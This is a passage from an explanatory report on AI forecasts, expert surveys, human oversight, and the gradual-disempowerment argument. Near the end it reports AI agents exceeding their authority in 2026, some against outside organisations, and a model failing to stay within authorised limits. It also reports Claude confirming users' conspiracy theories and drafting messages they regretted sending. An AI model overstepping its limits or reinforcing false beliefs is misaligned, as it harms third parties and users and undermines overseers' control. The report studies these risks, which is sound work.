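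Two cases are weak evidence of how often AI research succeeds, but their pattern of competent engineering and unconvincing science fits other evidence. Trehan and Chopra described four attempts at autonomous research in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) and found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution.

AI systems may be worse at choosing research ideas than they first seemed. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), Si and colleagues compared ideas from people and from AI in a study involving more than 100 natural language processing researchers, and reviewers rated the AI's ideas highly. In a later study, 43 researchers spent months carrying out ideas of both kinds, and the scores of the AI's ideas fell much further than those of the human ones.

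## Surveys of experts and the record of past forecasts

Laboratory results don't show how far automated research will go, so researchers have also surveyed large numbers of informed people. Most of the economists who answered expect growth to rise only a little, even if AI soon outperforms people at most work. AI researchers now expect human-level AI almost twenty years earlier than they did in 2016, although the date they give depends heavily on how the question is worded. Some older forecasts can also now be checked against what happened.

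### What each group expects if AI advances rapidly

The most detailed survey on growth is Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

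Participants first gave their overall forecasts for the US economy, then forecast the same figures for scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having a capability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

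The table gives the median forecasts of annual GDP growth. It combines the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts".

| Group | Overall, 2025–29 | Rapid AI, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid AI, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

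The forecasts for the late 2040s are more informative, because the earlier period mostly precedes the AI that the rapid scenario describes. No group's median is close to explosive growth. AI experts typically gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 9.3%, even if AI progressed rapidly. The economists' forecast of 3.5% is below the US average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973, though the population was growing faster then.

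On average, these economists gave moderate AI progress a 47% chance and rapid progress 14%, so doubt that AI will improve does not fully explain their growth forecasts. When they explained those forecasts, they most often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to spread. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and location, but could not correct for every reason someone might ignore the invitation. They also acknowledge that displaying past growth figures prominently in the survey may have pulled the forecasts toward those figures.

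### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 84% |
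| Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress | 16% |
| Disagreement about how far AI will progress | 0.3% |

They concluded that economists disagree far more about economics than about AI. But the last figure is small partly because most of these economists think AI progress makes little difference to growth. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter at 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, roughly what their medians imply, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to the overall forecast. If rapid progress raised growth to 30%, the same change in probability would add more than 3.5 points. So Cunningham could still be right about people who expect explosive growth, few of whom seem to have been in the sample.

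The scenarios are also broad enough that two people who both imagine rapid progress may picture quite different machines, and the calculation would count that difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small, because participants' written explanations describe fairly similar machines.

Still, faster AI progress alone may not lead many economists to change their forecasts. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 considered the rapid scenario more likely, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

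### Dates for human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of computer scientists, economists, company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys researchers who publish in the leading AI conferences and journals. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. The three sources cover different questions.

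| Source and date of answers | Event | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same | 2047 |
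| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian business press, reports that the first AI Impacts date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. Most of the change came after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, but respondents answered before most of the recent progress in AI.

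The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The even-odds date of 2050 assumes that this happens, and allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the date to about 2057.

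The institute had not asked this question before, but on a related one its panel now expects AI to matter more. In 2025 and 2026, the institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of social impact, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as farming. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

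Metaculus's earlier dates partly reflect easier tests. A system counts as weakly general if it passes a short conversation test, a language puzzle test and a school mathematics exam, and masters an old video game. To meet the definition behind the later date, a system must pass a longer conversation test, write programs and assemble a model car. In 2020 the site's forecasters put the first general system roughly fifty years away, so they have moved their date by much more than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys have.

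### Wording and who answers

AI Impacts' two dates are 56 years apart, although the two events are nearly the same. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in every occupation. Respondents evidently picture something different when they read "occupation". AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that leaving out the answers about occupations biases its headline date. The same is true of the 2042 date, so it shouldn't be cited alone as what researchers expect.

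Wording made much less difference when AI Impacts asked about extreme risks. According to its *FAQ*, the median answer to each of four versions of the question in 2023 was a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. In the latest survey, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%.

The choice of respondents can matter more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard University answered a version of the same question. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. People who attend an event about extinction from AI are likely to be worried already. The organisers also changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later.

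The AI Impacts survey has a milder version of this problem. AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% responded. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so their researchers are probably underrepresented.

The Forecasting Research Institute's scenario question offers only slow, moderate and rapid progress. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that someone who expects less than the slow scenario still has to choose it. Commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* point out that the question asked what other panellists would conclude in 2030, but the institute first reported the answers as forecasts of what would happen. A panellist certain of a borderline result might expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, while seeing no chance of clearly rapid progress.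 The institute later revised its report.

Surveys that repeat the same questions can show how much informed people disagree and whether their views are changing, but not who is right. AI researchers know how their systems work, but they may not know how soon other people's inventions will arrive or how businesses will use them.

### Opinions about an intelligence explosion

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, that asked four groups of experts how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would follow within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. Most therefore expected machines to surpass people eventually, but not as suddenly as Good described.

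AI Impacts' 2016 survey, whose results first appeared in 2017, asked participants how likely the argument for accelerating progress was to be broadly correct. In the survey's version, once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
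| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half thus gave the argument at least roughly even odds, and the 2023 survey found a similar division.

The closest newer poll, conducted by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, is much smaller, with 103 AI researchers. The Romanian outlet Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 26% thought AI could already improve itself with little human involvement, and another 21% expected this within two years. But Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 70% thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough. At least one respondent in six must therefore have thought that AI could improve itself now or within two years, but that present methods would not lead to superintelligence. Cybernews asked whether a feedback loop exists, not whether it would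 make progress ten times faster, so the poll can't show that support for Good's argument has grown.

### The dates set by Good, Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on the growth of computing power, as Kurzweil later did. In 1988 he estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion operations a second.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
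|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers as powerful as the brain by 2010 | Right on his estimate, but human-level AI did not follow |
| Moravec, late 1990s | Human-level machines by 2040 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
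| Kurzweil, 1999 | Machines pass the Turing test by 2029 | Open, with partial success |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Open |

Moravec's first forecast shows why computing power alone is a poor basis for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Supercomputers passed his threshold in the early 2000s, years earlier than he predicted, but nobody yet knew how to program them to think like people.

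In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil has publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass a harder version, in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours. A machine could pass that version and still be unable to do most jobs.

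### Who grades Kurzweil?

Kurzweil has also made many smaller predictions. In 2010 he graded 147 that he had made in 1999 for 2009. He rated 127 of them, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct and three as wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions independently. They judged only about 42% of those for 2009 true or mostly true. A later group of volunteers judged about a quarter of his predictions for 2019 true or mostly true, and more than half plainly false.

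Kurzweil had predicted, for example, that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers. Speech-recognition software was on sale by then, but most people still typed. A grader who gives credit when a technology is available will score the predictions higher than one who requires that people use it. The volunteers' reputations did not depend on the result, which makes their figures more credible than his.

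### Always about twenty years away?

In 2012, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them decades old. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and much like earlier predictions that had already proved wrong. They also tested the popular suspicion that forecasters set the date just before their own expected death, and found no support for it.

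The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave a date of 2042, which was then 18 years away and well within the traditional range. But their earlier dates were 45 and 37 years away. They moved the event closer, whereas a habit of saying "twenty years" would have led them to keep postponing it. This may only mean that they now share the optimism of earlier forecasters.

### How AI 2027 has fared

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. This scenario describes, often month by month, how AI could take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Several of its writers expected a somewhat later date.

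In February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace and most of its other predictions were on track. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until around March 2028. The group graded itself, as Kurzweil did, but it conceded a substantial error in the direction that critics expected.

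In the scenario for late 2026, AI doubles the speed at which the leading company improves its algorithms. This measures something different from METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic, though the numbers are close. The scenario compares algorithmic progress with what people would achieve without AI, while METR's figure compares overall progress with that of earlier years.

The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its timelines slightly. Its main milestone is now an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

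### When experts expected too little

Forecasts of AI test scores have often been too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would reach by mid-2022 on a set of competition mathematics problems. The median forecast was about 13%, and the actual score was 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites his later finding that AI experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did.

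The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found a similar error in the forecasts from its 2022 tournament. AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Progress was again faster than experts expected in 2026, while the institute was still collecting their answers. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tests would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours in about six months, but the median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030.

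People remember such cases because they are striking, but experts have also overestimated progress. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, although AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan.

People who underestimate AI test scores may still be right about when AI will transform the economy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects the transition to take decades, could agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what follows from them. Good forecasts of test scores are therefore weak evidence that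 the same person's date for a singularity is right.

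## Whether human decision-making is being displaced

When AI will match people is a separate question from who will make decisions once it does. People could lose effective say over outcomes because machines act too fast for them, because competitors who hand decisions to machines drive out those who don't, or because people come to depend on machines too heavily to manage without them. None of these requires superintelligence, so researchers can already look for signs of each. They have found that people often supervise automated systems poorly, and that as users gain experience, they give AI agents more freedom. But people still make the most important decisions about AI, including decisions in 2026 to stop.

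### Machines that act before people can react

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common assumption that people can always step in and change what a machine is doing because they built it. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but thought they might do so only long after it had finished its task. By then it could be too late to intervene, as when a driver reacts too slowly to avoid a wall. Wiener noted that programs which learned to play checkers could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

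Stopping a machine takes information as well as an off switch. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because he doesn't feel where his limbs are. In another example, a factory produces as many bottles as it can, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. Bottle-making is slow by electronic standards, so what matters is how much harm a machine does before people respond:

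damage = damage per hour × hours needed to notice, decide and act

If a machine works ten times faster and people take just as long to respond, any damage it does before they respond is ten times as large. Operators can slow the machine down, detect trouble earlier or decide in advance what should stop it.

### The flash crash of 2010

The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 tested Wiener's argument. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell to about 9% below its previous close, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. That September, the two US market regulators attributed much of the fall to a program that an investment firm was using to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the recent volume of trading, regardless of price. Other firms' programs rapidly bought and resold the contracts among themselves, which raised the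 volume and made the selling program go even faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas a sale of the same size earlier that year, with people adjusting the pace, had taken the firm more than five hours.

The futures exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Nobody could have made that decision in time, but people had written the rule beforehand. Regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares, and since 2013 a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index has stopped the whole American stock market for 15 minutes. That happened four times in March 2020.

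The crash supports Wiener's warning, but it also shows that people can control machines much faster than themselves by setting limits in advance. This works well in markets because a short closure does little harm and exchanges can cancel bad trades, as they did with more than 20,000 in 2010. Even so, nearly 1,300 pauses on a single day in August 2015 made some funds harder to price. Pausing and cancelling wouldn't work for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air, or for a missile strike, which can't be undone.

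### Losing to whoever delegates more

A company may keep running machines that it knows outpace its managers, because it would lose customers if it slowed down. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up. They expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind too.

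How quickly AI displaces human decision-making depends on how much advantage delegation brings. Suppose companies that let AI make their decisions start with 10% of a market and grow 5% a year relative to their rivals. After 20 years they have 23% of the market. If they grow 20% a year instead, they have 81%. Governments would have decades to respond in the slower case, but not in the faster one.

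The advantage also has to outweigh the losses from mistakes. In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors later closed the service, while its more cautious competitor Waymo expanded. Companies that give up control too early can therefore lose out to competitors, as long as regulators and customers can see what went wrong.

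Human oversight doesn't always improve decisions, however. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Working together tended to improve results where people outperformed the AI and worsen them where the AI outperformed people. If AI becomes the better decision-maker at more tasks, companies will have a growing incentive to remove the person who checks it, even if they are under no pressure to act faster.

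### Dependence and lost skills

In the third route, people hand a task to a machine because it is convenient, stop practising it and eventually can't take it back. The computer scientist Bill Joy publicised this danger in 2000, and experiments on over-reliance have examined its early stages.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that was usually right but missed certain events. Students without the aid noticed 97% of those events, while students with it noticed 59%. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the instruments showed it was wrong.

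Professionals make similar mistakes with newer systems. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave 758 management consultants business problems, including one they chose because AI would probably get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants working without AI solved that problem, compared with 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4. But on tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results.

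People's skills may also decline. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the clinics adopted it. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

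An experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students suggests that whether chatbots harm learning depends largely on their design. Bastani and colleagues found that students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam, taken without it, than students who had never had access to one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

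People can also trust machines too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often refused to use it, even after seeing that it outperformed human forecasters. The experiments don't show whether too much or too little trust will be more common as AI improves.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues combine competition and dependence into an argument about whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and cooperation to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far. Their argument doesn't assume a sudden leap in AI capabilities or a machine that plots to take power.

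Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output. Workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, although the official measure of their share for American businesses recently fell to a record low. Most people have money to spend because companies need their work, and their spending gives companies a reason to make what they want. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would no longer be the main way most people get a share of what the economy produces. Strikes would no longer put pressure on employers, and a harmful industry that people refused to work for could use AI instead. Companies and individuals would also stop investing in human skills that they expected machines to replace, which would make replacement more likely.

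Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps through shares or government payments, while machines direct a growing part of the economy for purposes that matter little to anyone. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, even though the economy as a whole is rich.

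Ideas and customs have spread from person to person, so a belief that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems also created and passed on ideas, harmful beliefs could spread without healthy human communities. Their example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, and the accounts became part of the data used to train later models, including those of other companies. The personality spread partly because these models could easily imitate it, though the harm was small.

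States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which often give their citizens little say. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones.

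Protecting people in one of these systems could weaken their position in another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, citizens would rely on the state for their living at a time when it no longer needed them. Companies that profit from replacing workers would also have money to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence permanently, and that this could plausibly end in human extinction. They propose measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and making democratic processes faster. They expect limits on AI to be only stopgaps, because companies and countries will try harder to evade them as they become more expensive to follow.

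The argument includes a mechanism for each step but no estimate of how strong the pressures are. The comparison with oil states is also open to doubt. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and did not find that oil and mineral wealth generally made them less democratic. Pensioners, who do little paid work, keep considerable political influence in many democracies. These cases suggest that people can keep established rights when their labour is no longer needed, although in every case the state still needed some people to work.

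### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. People will own the machines even if nobody earns wages. If AI systems don't own property, all the income from their work goes to human owners, and if they do earn money, governments can tax it. People with money would also decide which films, books and companions succeed, even if AI made all of them.

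The notes then question how competition would disempower the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If AI does what its users want, these people could ask it where their rivalry is heading and negotiate a way out. The notes rate the loss of power by all humans, despite well-behaved AI, as about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing its own goals.

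This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but everyone outside the small group that kept control would still lose it. Those few people might not be fully in charge either, because companies and governments deploy most powerful AI systems, and an organisation can pursue growth or survival in ways that none of its members would choose.

Another question in the notes is whether handing over decisions is bad. If AI is honest, competent and committed to people's interests, people might get more of what they want by relying on it than by using their own flawed judgement. But someone has to be able to check that the AI still meets those conditions, and the experiments on over-reliance show that people easily stop checking.

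Another criticism comes from Jedlička (2026), who objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that holds it back. He expects organised opposition and sharp changes in public attitudes. In his view, the expectation of powerful AI could alone cause a major social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

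Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they think economic pressure would also weaken the governments and movements that resisted. Jedlička is right that they don't show why the pressure would be stronger. But conflict wouldn't necessarily leave people in control. A government that feared unrest, for example, might adopt automated surveillance sooner.

### AI as normal technology

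The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor presented the main opposing view in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great changes, but over decades and under human control. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of a method, such as a language model, from its use in products, such as an AI code editor, and from the spread of those products. Companies and individuals then have to learn what a product is good for and change how they work. AI methods can therefore advance very fast while adoption remains slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

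Narayanan and Kapoor treat control of AI as something people design. Engineers can limit what a system has permission to do, monitor it, and build in a way to shut it down, as exchanges did with trading halts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more people to work on specifying and supervising what AI does as machines take over more tasks. According to a summary by Aalborg University, which assigns their essay to students, they believe existing institutions are enough to maintain human control.

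The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes a similar argument about individual products. A more capable agent isn't necessarily more autonomous, because a developer can build a very capable agent that still asks for approval. The paper describes five roles for the user, from an operator who directs every step to an observer who can only watch and use an emergency stop.

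The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objects to calling technology autonomous. In *The First Church of Robotics* (2010), he argued that such language leads people to trust algorithms they should check, and that people must take responsibility for every task a machine performs. A bank's managers buy the program that refuses a loan, set its threshold and decide whether anyone can appeal, even though the bank may tell the customer that "the algorithm" refused. In the flash crash, somebody chose to let a program sell $4.1 billion of contracts regardless of price.

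Lanier's point matters for deciding who is responsible, but it doesn't refute Wiener. People can be fully to blame for starting a machine and still be unable to stop it in time. Lanier's point also doesn't rule out displacement through competition, in which each manager chooses freely but together they produce a result none of them wanted.

*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, argues that slow early adoption does not make AI similar to earlier inventions. Electricity also spread gradually, but a power station can't make plans or learn its supervising engineer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparison is therefore better evidence about how quickly organisations change than about what happens once they have handed over most of their decisions to AI.

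### What the two sides predict

Kulveit and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect change to be slow, so slow adoption alone can't show whose view is right. The two arguments imply different answers to other questions.

| What to watch | If gradual disempowerment is under way | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of risky decisions | Companies drop it when their rivals do | Companies keep it where mistakes are costly |
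| New limits after a serious failure | They are weak, or companies soon evade them | They last, as trading halts have |
| Freedom that users give AI | It catches up quickly with what AI can do | It stays well behind for decades |
| Governments that need less human labour | They pay less attention to voters | They still answer to courts and elections |
| Work without AI | People lose the ability to do it | People keep it where it matters |

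Governments still depend heavily on human labour, so nobody can yet test the prediction about voters. Researchers have begun to measure how much freedom people give AI.

### How much freedom users give AI agents

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use agents built on its models, including its programming agent, Claude Code. The study covered millions of interactions, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. A summary on the website jc-aiwiki gives the main figures.

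| Measure | Earlier, or new users | Later, or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Longest uninterrupted runs (top 0.1%), October 2025 to January 2026 | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes |
| Use of automatic approval for every action | 20% | Over 40% |
| How often users interrupt Claude | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users approve fewer steps in advance and interrupt more often. The two are consistent, since someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. Many users seem to move from giving permission to watching for trouble. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly they notice a mistake, which is the question Wiener raised. The figures don't measure how many mistakes they miss.

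The typical run stayed at about 45 seconds, so the growth came from a small minority of very long runs. The growth continued steadily between model releases, which suggests that users were learning to trust abilities the models already had. Anthropic's study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption lags behind capability. But if the longest runs kept nearly doubling every three months, in less than a year they would last a full working day.

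### Disempowering patterns in conversations with Claude

Programmers can usually test what an agent has produced, but people who ask a chatbot whether to leave their partner have no such test. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that asking for such advice undermines people's own judgement. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic.

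Under this definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it leads to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really the person's own, or to actions that conflict with the person's values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigation device is not disempowered.

A chat record rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They compare this potential to that of a visit to the doctor, where the patient depends on the doctor's knowledge but usually benefits. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

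The severe rates for values and actions come from learn-anthropic's *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes conversations with moderate potential, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the severe rate. The column probably misses many cases, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. In the cases the researchers found, some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude confirmed, and others had sent messages Claude wrote and then regretted them, with "It wasn't me" a typical comment.

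Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Users had mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts, and they rarely pushed back. They also rated these conversations more favourably than average. A company that trains its models on users' approval could therefore encourage the pattern without intending to.

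Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* stresses that Claude's influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases. The low rates support this, but they are measured per conversation rather than per person. If severe distortion of beliefs occurred at random, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a one-in-three chance of experiencing it at least once that year. The true share of people affected is probably much lower, because some users have many of these conversations and most have none. At 100 million conversations a day, the paper's illustrative figure, there would be about 76,000 severe cases daily.

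Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users submitted with feedback. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models had changed, people had come to trust AI more, or different people were giving feedback. The study is good evidence that some people already surrender personal decisions to AI. It provides little evidence about companies or governments, although the researchers suggest a connection. If people who let AI shape their judgement get more done than those who don't, competition could spread values that nobody consciously chose.

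### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at more than one company acted beyond their authority, in some cases against outside organisations, and at least one company identified its own agents as the cause only after the episode was over. Wiener warned about such delays. The companies' responses are evidence that people could still intervene.

In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training again and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of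 GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions delayed valuable products in a very competitive industry, so they count against the claim that competition already leaves companies no choice. But competition still influences what companies decide. In February, Semafor had reported that Anthropic was dropping its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

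Executives at a handful of companies made all of these decisions, and most of the people affected by AI had no part in them. The pauses were also relatively easy. OpenAI's customers could keep using the models it had already released, and no hospital or power grid depended on one still in training. Stopping a system that runs hospital admissions or a country's payments would be much harder, especially if the staff who once did the work had left or forgotten how. Regulators could find out before an emergency whether hospitals and payment operators can work without AI by requiring them to practise it, as airlines require pilots to practise flying by hand.

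## The same trajectory read as catastrophe and as deliverance

The companies that paused work on their own AI systems in 2026 also promise that such systems will bring enormous benefits. Other people expect the same machines at about the same time but foresee only ruin or only deliverance. Comparing texts that share a forecast shows what their authors disagree about, which is seldom the speed of progress.

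### Kurzweil, Joy and Moravec

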